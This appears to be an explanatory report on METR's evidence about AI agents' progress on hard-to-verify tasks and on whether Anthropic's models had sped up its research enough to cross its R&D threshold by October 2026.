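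This evidence doesn't establish how fast agents are improving at work that software can't grade. Kwa and colleagues used only automatically scored tasks, even for the messy ones, and two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. The comparison with maintainers' reviews was inconclusive about whether the gap is widening. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

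Naam argues that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and a shortfall against an extrapolation is weaker evidence than a shortfall against benchmark results from the same months. But if Naam is right, the gap could become large. For example, if the horizon for gradable work starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon for hard-to-grade work starts at four hours and doubles every eight, they would reach 1,024 hours and 32 hours after two years. The gap would have grown from fourfold to 32-fold.

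METR reasons that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if model judges can provide useful training rewards for subjective work. The judges' known biases would then affect training as well as grading.

### Applying the procedure to Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when AI speeds up the company's work enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI development more closely. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). It then invited METR to examine the claim.

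The capability in question is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which depends on both the company and its AI. No benchmark measures this directly. Before Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days to judge how much it might speed up research, but stated that the testing wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold. For its later investigation, METR compared how steeply an index combining the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose in two periods.

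Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible.

A company's index should rise faster if AI has doubled the speed of its research, but it could also rise faster without that if the company bought more computing power or if the earlier period was unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in computing isn't the explanation, but it acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure it calls very uncertain. If the 80% were exact, AI alone would account for a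 speed-up of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), with a range of 1.4 to 2.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this attribution.

METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers work that is easy to verify. It includes hardly any work like choosing a research direction or recognising a failed project. Anthropic's employees do that work, and in informal polls some put their personal speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The index could also understate future improvement if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

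The evidence therefore supports only the claim that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous period, and that AI was probably the main cause. It doesn't show that the August statement was wrong when Anthropic made it, or that the company is still below the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it.

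With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, whether Anthropic needs the extra protections now depends on the standard of proof. It needs them now if it must act unless it can show that the speed-up is below two, but not yet if it must act only once somebody has shown that the speed-up is above two.
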